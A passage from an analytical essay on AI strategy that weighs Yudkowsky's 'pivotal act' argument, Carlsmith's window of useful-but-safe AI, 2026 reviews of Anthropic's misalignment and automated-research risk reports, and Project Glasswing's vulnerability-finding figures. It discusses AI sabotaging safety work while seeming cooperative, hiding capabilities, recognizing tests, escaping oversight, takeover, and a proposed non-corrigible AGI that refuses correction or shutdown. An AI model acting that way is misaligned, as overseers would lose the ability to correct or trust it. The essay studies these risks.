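The example is a rough measure of power. Burning the chips once would not be enough, because factories would make more, so the act has to include some lasting control over chip production. Intelligence also does little to shorten physical work. Even a very good design for tiny machines still needs a factory, parts that take months to arrive, and repeated testing. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had a precisely known target and probably two governments behind it, yet it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach almost every rival.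 But these obstacles would slow an autonomous system as much as a supervised one, so they are not an argument for autonomy.

### From "very capable" to "autonomous"

Premise 4 is about capability and leaves open whether the AI has to act without approval. A system could in principle work out how to disable the world's GPUs, hand the plan to people and wait for a decision. To show that only an autonomous system could be decisive, the argument also needs the premise that people could not carry out or meaningfully approve what the AI proposes. Yudkowsky's list contains most of the material for this premise.

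Part of the argument is that an operation that must finish before rivals respond cannot wait for people to confer. Rivals would notice a failed attempt to destroy their hardware, so there would be few chances to try again. Machines spread across the world would also face situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose an operation involves a million separate decisions and a person needs one minute to review each. A thousand reviewers would take about 17 hours. That would be too slow if rivals could respond within an hour, but the delay would hardly matter if they needed a month. Speed is therefore a good argument for autonomy in sudden attacks, but not in projects that take as long as building a factory.

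The other part of the argument applies to slow plans too. Yudkowsky argues that if people need an AI to find a plan, the plan must depend on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out its results. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. Human approval of such a plan would be a formality, and the AI would have authority in practice.

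This argument is serious, but it relies on a stricter standard for approval than people usually apply. Regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He calls the opposite claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. I expect that no amount of this kind of checking helps much with a secret move against an adversary, which happens once and cannot have a trial. It helps a great deal with a software repair or a research result that people can test before relying on it.

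For Yudkowsky, the missing premise matters little, because he thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape control merely by producing text that they read. On that view, human approval does not remove the danger, so his argument shows at most that only a *dangerous* system could be decisive. The further claim, that the system must be autonomous, holds only for acts too fast or too obscure for people to judge.

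### Will others catch up, and does restraint only delay them?

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Open models now trail the frontier by months, so capabilities have spread faster than he assumed. But no one has yet built the kind of system he has in mind, and it might need more computing power than most actors will be able to afford for some time.

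A different objection is that a dangerous system in the wrong hands need not be decisive if others can defend against it. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if powerful AIs can fight with a technology that meets two conditions. It must be cheap to develop or easy to develop in secret, and it must either favour attack over defence or let a small advantage in intelligence outweigh a large one in resources. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a difficult development process, which has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. The nanotechnology Yudkowsky describes would cost a few hundred dollars. If no technology meets both conditions, a large number of reasonably aligned AIs could hold off even the strongest hostile one, provided it was not too far ahead and they did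 not collude with it.

Tyre doubts that the world will be so lucky, because defence must have the advantage in every technology and an aggressor needs only one that favours attack. Even if defence has the advantage when the first very capable AIs arrive, the next generation may reverse it a few months later by inventing something new. A reader objected that Russia could also choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine, yet did not win quickly. Tyre was unsure how to answer, but suggested that aggressors usually want to conquer things, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough if it wanted only to destroy. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on somebody, or some AI, wanting destruction or total victory enough to ignore the consequences.

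Christiano partly agrees with Yudkowsky about restraint. He thinks a policy of not building powerful AI needs the kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer, but he gives it a much higher chance of success than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Delay would have some value even on Yudkowsky's account, since he says that people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, and that a textbook from the future might let them do it in six months. If restraint delayed powerful AI by several decades, later developers might know how to build it safely. Yudkowsky would reply that time alone is not enough when the first serious failure kills everyone, because people would have no chance to learn from it.

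### Whether one act has to do it

Christiano rejects the idea that any single action has to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. They could also take up the easy opportunities to gain money and influence that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *AI for AI safety*, where he describes a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which a great many people and AI systems each make an improvement, none of them dramatic.

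Many small improvements can add up to a large one if each reduces the whole risk. A hundred measures that each removed 3% of the remaining yearly risk would together remove about 95% of it. But if each measure closes only one route to catastrophe, and attackers move to whichever route is still open, closing 99 out of 100 might achieve very little. Tyre's point that attackers choose where to attack is therefore a real problem for Carlsmith's picture, though a smaller one for measures that are not tied to a particular route. Better alignment methods, for example, reduce the number of AIs that go wrong, and restraint reduces the number of people who have dangerous AIs.

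Splitting up the work also does not prove that weak AI can do each part. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defence system" instead of "pivotal act", because nobody knows what form the protection would take. Such a system would still need AI that is aligned and very capable.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts that there are no weak pivotal acts but thinks the world could reach the same result through what he calls a pivotal process. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but if many states and companies each designed, built or installed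 a part of it, the change would come piecemeal and frighten people less.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are. His questions are fair for this example, since a network with the authority to disable any computer is very powerful no matter how many institutions built it. They are much weaker objections to Christiano's examples, which involve no such network.

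### The harm done by planning a pivotal act

A plan for a pivotal act can do damage long before anyone carries it out. Critch's earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), considers an AI company that plans to use its AGI to shut down all its competitors by force. The company has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These employees get on badly with outsiders and begin to distrust one another as the team grows. If they obtain a powerful technology, they feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Rivals hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder.

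Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore stop the others. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. He even thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this.

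Christiano points out that a company strong enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate almost anything else, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. The same problem arises between countries. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat, even when the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival.

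The earlier comparison between a pivotal act and gradual stabilization counted only the chance that the act itself would cause the catastrophe. It should also include the risks of racing and of preventive war in the years before the act.

A commenter on Critch's essay objected that he had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were greater than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act separately from the intentions that lead up to it. That is true, but it does not show which option is harder. Another sceptical reader later became slightly less so because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work, though a ban still looked unlikely.

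### Whether a useful AI must be a dangerous one

Yudkowsky's main reason for premise 4 is that people would already have performed any act that did not require superhuman thought. But people leave many things undone because they lack the labour. Rewriting the world's old, insecure software would take an enormous number of patient programmers, though no ideas beyond those of a good programmer. An AI that supplied millions of hours of ordinary, competent programming could make such a project possible without surpassing people at any step, and people could check each step.

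Christiano expects AI to speed up research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. He also expects early powerful systems to take on large projects by combining skills learned on small tasks that give quick feedback. This answers another of Yudkowsky's points, that no one can safely train an AI by letting it fail at a pivotal act a thousand times.

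Still, a large supply of ordinary competence could be dangerous. A million programmers who can repair software can also attack it, as Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars suggests. Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for a range of capability in which AI is very useful but cannot yet overpower humanity. Whether such a range exists also depends on the precautions people take, because an AI that is too capable to be safe through weakness alone might still be safe if it is confined.

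### Aligned systems that nobody coordinates

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that disaster could follow even if researchers solve alignment and AI systems reliably do what their owners want. The first owners of AGI may lack the means or the courage for a pivotal act. Self-improving AI would then spread until someone tells theirs to hide, grow stronger and take over. It could build its own factories underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. They would all do better if everyone held back, but each fears losing everything to the first who doesn't.

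Having few owners helps, but it may not help for long. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the made-up rate used at the beginning, nine owners would produce a risk of about 4% a year and about 90% over fifty years. Nuclear deterrence has lasted with nine states, as Herd notes, but it relies on the victim being able to identify the attacker and strike back, which a hidden AI would try to prevent.

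One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first to attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a successful attack would be one. Herd replied that an act can be feasible and still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst actor might be the one to try it. Another commenter expected every owner to have superhuman advisers, who would foresee the disaster and look for a cooperative way to avoid it. This offers some hope, but players in a prisoner's dilemma can understand their situation perfectly and still not trust each other.

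Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is similarly pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. Herd summarizes Byrnes as focusing on vicious near-term attacks, especially ones that set off a nuclear war. Herd thinks that scenario is less likely than his own.

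Byrnes considers three extreme remedies. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, build a massive defence against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe, or rely on a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, meaning that it does not accept correction or shutdown by people. The third remedy comes closer than anything in Yudkowsky's premises to an argument for autonomy itself, because a defender that has to wait for permission is at a disadvantage against an attacker that doesn't, and the disadvantage grows as people trust the defender less. But the friendly AGI's goals would have to be right from the start, because nobody could correct a mistake in them later. Byrnes thinks the world is unlikely to adopt any of these measures.

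Herd came to think that a handful of AGIs under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, use their own AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments agree. In a later edit, he added that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. His argument assumes that attackers have a large advantage. Some of his readers doubted this, and one thought only biotechnology came close to giving attackers such an advantage.

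### Three proposed weak acts

To refute Yudkowsky, a proposal has to use an AI too weak to be dangerous, achieve something people could not have done without that AI, and stop others for a long time from causing a catastrophe. Three proposals come fairly close.

An AI could write a textbook on how to build safe AI, and human experts could check it. Yudkowsky's own metaphor makes this attractive. He compares the missing knowledge about alignment to the ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero and works much better in large neural networks than the complicated functions researchers had used for decades. Once somebody has suggested an idea like that, anyone can try it. If the missing knowledge is equally simple, experts might recognize it when they read it.

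A method can pass every test on weak systems and still fail on a strong one, and a deceptive author could choose it for that reason. Experts would need a way to verify that the method still works at capability levels too dangerous for experiments. Even a perfect textbook would not stop anyone who ignored it. If the safe methods also made AI cheaper or more useful, most companies would adopt them, but a terrorist would have no reason to. The textbook might therefore solve the hardest technical problem without refuting premise 3.

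**Whole brain emulation** means copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person does. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help with neuroscience, brain scanning, mapping the connections between brain cells, and animal experiments. Emulations of a few trustworthy people, running much faster than biological brains, might then do centuries of alignment work in a few years. A commenter on Critch's second essay liked emulation as an alternative to melting GPUs.

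Tool AI would suit most of the scientific work in brain emulation, and researchers could compare a simulated piece of brain tissue with a real one. But emulation is a long research programme, and AI capabilities spread in months. Somebody would probably build smarter-than-human AI by an easier route before anyone could run a human mind on a computer. The first emulations would also be very powerful people, whom everyone else would have to trust. Emulation could therefore work only if something else had already stopped the AI race for long enough, and that would be the pivotal act.

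AI could help bring about a treaty by explaining the risks to the public, helping negotiators find deals and making promises easier to verify. Carlsmith mentions all three. Yudkowsky dismisses a cruder version, in which GPT-4 posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, saying it would not stop a single laboratory.

An AI that persuades people by presenting good evidence and answering questions meets the safety condition, since it is not very dangerous and people can check what it tells them. It may still fail to win support for the treaty, because people may not listen and opponents can use the same tools. An AI that could reliably make presidents and parliaments agree would be far more effective, but it could also make them agree to anything else. It therefore fails the safety condition, and Yudkowsky counts the ability to treat people as manipulable machinery among the marks of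 a dangerous system. However the treaty gets signed, it protects people only if somebody detects violations and responds to them.

None of the three refutes Yudkowsky's conclusion as he states it. Persuasion comes closest, because governments could respond to good evidence, even if politics makes that unlikely.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares recommend

Yudkowsky argues that if people intend to save the world by building AGI, they will need a dangerous system, and he thinks nobody is on course to make such a system safe. He concludes that they should not build it. He and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Carlsmith quotes a statement of their position, as of early 2024, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. It should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by emulation, and leave alignment to the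 smarter people who result. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a long global pause.

*The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, calls on governments to halt development. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, discussed the idea in May 2026 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

Premise 2 allows for one exception, a worldwide halt. This does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, because that claim covers only acts that have to wait for AI, and governments could agree to a halt today without AI. If a halt is possible but difficult, a modest AI that made violations easier to detect might be enough to bring one about, even if it was far from able to burn the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky's premises do not exclude this, but they suggest that the AI would be helping with the smaller part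 of the problem, because governments' lack of will to stop has so far been a bigger obstacle than their lack of tools.

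## Is there a level of AI that is useful enough and still safe

If Yudkowsky is right, no AI can be both strong enough to save the world and too weak to threaten it. Carlsmith thinks such an AI might be possible if people ask it for something less dramatic than a pivotal act. His 2025 essay sets out a strategy that depends on this "sweet spot" of useful and safe AI, though he admits that it may not exist or last.

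### Carlsmith's strategy

Carlsmith thinks safety depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step in development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back. Strength in one factor can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if safety research is slow but restraint is reliable, developers could wait. Restraint is much less useful without risk evaluation, because nobody would know when to apply it.

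AI could strengthen all three. Researchers already use it to monitor other models' reasoning for signs of cheating, and it might later run whole research projects. It could also design safety tests and help with treaties. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is especially promising because forecasts can be checked against events, which makes it easier to train an AI to forecast and to grade the results.

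While AI provided this help, it would also be helping developers build more capable AI. In what Carlsmith calls the capabilities feedback loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In the safety feedback loop, people use AI that they can control to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI. For the strategy to work, the safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. But Carlsmith notes that if developers stop building more capable systems, safety researchers don't get better ones either.

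An AI is in the window if it could greatly strengthen the security factors and would have no realistic chance of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The same model might therefore be in the window as a supervised agent but outside it if given wide authority over computer networks.

The strategy has five steps. Developers reach the window, or create it by improving their precautions. They stay there for as long as possible, which takes restraint. They learn to draw out the abilities that matter for safety, and they use those abilities to do a lot of safety work. The fifth step, in Carlsmith's words, is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that." For that to happen, the work would have to produce either a lasting halt or good reason to trust the motives of stronger systems. Carlsmith calls the range beyond the window the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower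 humanity and people rely on it choosing not to.

If political support for slowing down is limited, the best time to use it may be inside the window, when each extra month provides very useful AI labour. Carlsmith does not treat this as settled, because early restraint could make later restraint easier by giving governments practice and institutions. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the edge of disaster and promises to slow down at the last moment.

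### How long the window would last

Suppose a single number can measure capability. Let U be the level at which AI becomes useful enough to help greatly, and D the level at which it becomes dangerous given present countermeasures. If capability doubles every d months, it reaches U × 2^(t/d) after t months in the window. Setting this equal to D gives the length of the window:

d × log₂(D/U)

The window exists only if D is greater than U. The most recent estimate for d comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The table also shows results for twice and half that speed. The ratios are invented, because nobody has measured U or D.

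| D/U | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No window | No window | No window |
| 2 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 8 | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 32 | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If AI becomes dangerous only at eight times the level at which it becomes useful, people have a window of about 11 months between the two. Halving the speed of progress would double that window. A complete six-month pause during the window would extend it to about 17 months, but an earlier pause of the same length would only delay its start.

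Better countermeasures can lengthen the window as much as slower progress can. If D starts at eight times U and then doubles every 7.2 months, capability gains on it at half the usual rate, and the window again lasts 21.6 months. If D doubled every 3.6 months, capability would never catch up. The safety loop would then outpace the capabilities loop, but this is a very demanding standard because security would have to improve as fast as AI does.

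If progress speeds up, the formula overestimates how long a given ratio lasts. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. A ratio of 8 then lasts just under nine months. Even an enormous ratio would last less than 18 months, because the doubling times add up to no more than that.

### Why task length is a poor measure of U and D

METR introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

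The trend has been fairly robust. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used a sizable share of computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

Individual measurements are much less reliable. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or 13 months of progress at the current rate. So the uncertainty about one model was larger than the whole window in the 11-month example. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but a developer trying to stop just before D would need far more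 precision than this.

A 50% success rate can also be high enough for useful work but too low for harm that requires many steps. An AI that finds a correct repair half the time is very useful if engineers can recognize and discard the failures. An AI that had to complete ten steps in a row without being caught, with a 50% chance at each, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. D may therefore depend more on reliability and concealment than on the length of the tasks the AI can sometimes finish.

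The most serious difficulty is that AI does better on tasks with checkable answers than on work that needs judgement. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours on the company's real work, far below 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

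A gap of that size would change the date of the window, but not necessarily its length. If helping and overpowering people both require messy real-world work, U and D both rise by a factor of 33 on METR's scale. At the current rate, the window would open 18 months later and last just as long. If only the helpful work is messy, U rises by a factor of 33 while D stays the same, and a window with a ratio of 8 disappears. If only the dangerous work is messy, the same window grows from 11 months to 29.

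There are arguments both ways on whether AI will become useful enough before it becomes dangerous. AI may learn to hack before it can do useful research, because a break-in either works or fails, which gives clear feedback for practice, while choosing a good research direction takes judgement. On the other hand, disempowering humanity would mean dealing with many people who were trying to prevent it, and no benchmark gives much practice at that.

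### Where the frontier stood in 2026

The best public evidence about D comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

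The July models were probably below D for this threat, but the review does not show how far below. They were safe because they were weak, so each improvement in capability makes them less safe, and at METR's rate task lengths would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. D may also be lower than Anthropic believed, since examples that the company withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

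Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. The review also concerned a model's own misbehaviour rather than misuse by people, for which D may be a good deal lower.

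METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's claims on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low catastrophic risk, for the July models, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was probably right about the level of danger both times but had not shown it, which is a poor record of risk evaluation for a strategy that depends on noticing D before reaching it.

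The evidence about U comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. An index combining many benchmarks gave 1.9, but equally reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

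Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The doubling is also different from how much faster staff say they work. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a long training run.

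The assessment is fairly good evidence that AI has passed U for speeding up AI development, but it did not measure safety research. Paul Christiano expected that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly accelerate alignment research. If he is right, frontier AI has reached or is close to U for alignment research too. The two kinds of research share a lot of ordinary work, including the slow work of implementing experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

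AI is weaker at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of risk evaluation, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI in late 2026 is therefore probably useful enough to implement and run many safety experiments, but only starting to be useful for deciding which ones are worth running.

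### Whether danger could come first

The most direct objection is that AI becomes dangerous at or below the capability level at which it becomes useful enough. Yudkowsky's claim that helpful and harmful abilities generalize together suggests this, and Carlsmith accepts that AI could even become able to disempower humanity before it is able to help. He also quotes Leahy and colleagues, who say that using AI to solve alignment has an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely rely on AI's help.

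But people give a helpful AI computers, data and permission, and they correct its mistakes, while a hostile AI with the same abilities would have to obtain these things secretly or by force. This is a good reason to expect D to exceed U for modest kinds of help, and the 2026 evidence fits it. Anthropic's models were already speeding up research while METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from them low. The window between U and D narrows as the help people want from AI becomes more ambitious. Yudkowsky has in mind a pivotal act, for which U is much higher, so the evidence does not refute him.

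Even if some level of AI is both useful enough and safe, people may be unable to get it to use the abilities they need. They might not be able to tell good safety work from bad, or the AI might sabotage the work while appearing to cooperate. Both problems are most serious in research and matter much less for output that people can check, such as a computer-verified proof or a forecast that soon turns out right or wrong.

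Failing to draw out an AI's ability does not make the AI safer. People benefit from an ability only if they can get the AI to use it for them, whereas a hostile AI would need only to use it for itself. Poor elicitation therefore raises, in practice, the capability level at which AI becomes useful enough (U), but doesn't change the level at which it becomes dangerous (D). It can also make the AI look weaker than it is, so people overestimate how far it is from D.

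### Whether the window would pass too quickly

A window of a few months may be of little use, and several forecasts made in November 2026 imply that progress will get faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires observed or expected progress at twice the earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

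The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the same day by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. These forecasts draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

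In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must lead to more research even if computing power stays fixed, and the research must yield enough further improvement. Davidson argues that a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

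Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. If that happened as the window opened, the 11 months in the example would shrink to about 3.5 to 5.5 months. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of the acceleration METR has observed, so it would be a mistake to halve it again to account for that acceleration.

A short window can still contain a lot of work. If automation made safety research and capabilities research both three times faster, the window would last a third as long but allow the same amount of safety research. Automation helps with running experiments and writing software, but not much with building factories, passing laws or persuading a rival government, which would have to fit into a third of the time. Carlsmith also gives two reasons to doubt that safety research would keep up. The abilities it needs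 may arrive later than those that speed up AI development, and companies may choose to use most of their AI labour for development anyway.

### Whose capability, and for which job

In comments on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected to the whole framework. He thought that treating capability as one quantity was an oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model. He was more critical of the idea that AI is safe up to a single level. He argued that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable AI it would deploy safely in practice. These levels also differ between companies, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

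Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned many of these complications in an earlier essay and had chosen to keep things simple. He still found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep up. This is a fair defence of using the picture to organize the problem, but not of using the formula for one careful company and applying the answer to the world.

Suppose the leading developer's models become dangerous at eight times U, but a freely downloadable model, which nobody monitors or confines, becomes dangerous at twice U. If open models follow the leader by three months and improve at the same rate, the leader's own window lasts 10.8 months, but the world's window closes after 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 months, when the open models reach their lower threshold. If the leader alone slows to half speed, its own window doubles, but the world still has 6.6 months. Extending the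 world's window would require restraint that covers the followers, or defences that make unmonitored models less dangerous.

Each job also has its own U. Carlsmith suggests that helping people coordinate may take less capability than alignment research does. If it took one eighth as much, AI would become useful for coordination about 11 months earlier at the current rate, and people could use that time to arrange restraint that would lengthen the later research window. AI seems to have become useful for finding software flaws even earlier, judging by what defenders achieved with Mythos Preview, but in that job useful capability is hard to separate from dangerous capability.

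## Software defence and the limits of human review

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. It is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a strong model first. About 50 organizations that build or maintain essential software took part initially. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that several of them were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

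Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. This is the most informative part of Glasswing because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage of the work. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can't measure what they have achieved.

### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

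The model first scans a project's code and lists candidates, which are crashes or guesses that something is wrong. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is, checks whether a patch already exists and writes a report. Anthropic or the firm sends the report to the project's maintainers, the people responsible for the code, with a proposed patch where possible. Some maintainers ask for the findings without the outside check. The maintainers then write and release a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

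Anthropic (2026) published the first column of figures below on its disclosure dashboard in May, and Anthropic published the second in November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (part of the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
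| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models and leave out some duplicate reports. Still, in the 23 weeks between the two dates, Claude produced about 640 new candidates a week, the outside firms checked about 190, and maintainers released about 23 patches. At that pace the firms would need roughly three years to work through the backlog, even if scanning stopped today. Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step".

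The table omits installation because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix. Millions of computers may still be running the old version.

The 94.2% figure covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms had checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. The model is less reliable about severity than about whether a flaw exists. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

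Maintainers were struggling even before most of these reports reached them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by passing the work to people who have even less time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes what happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the six he had confirmed were of low severity.

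### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

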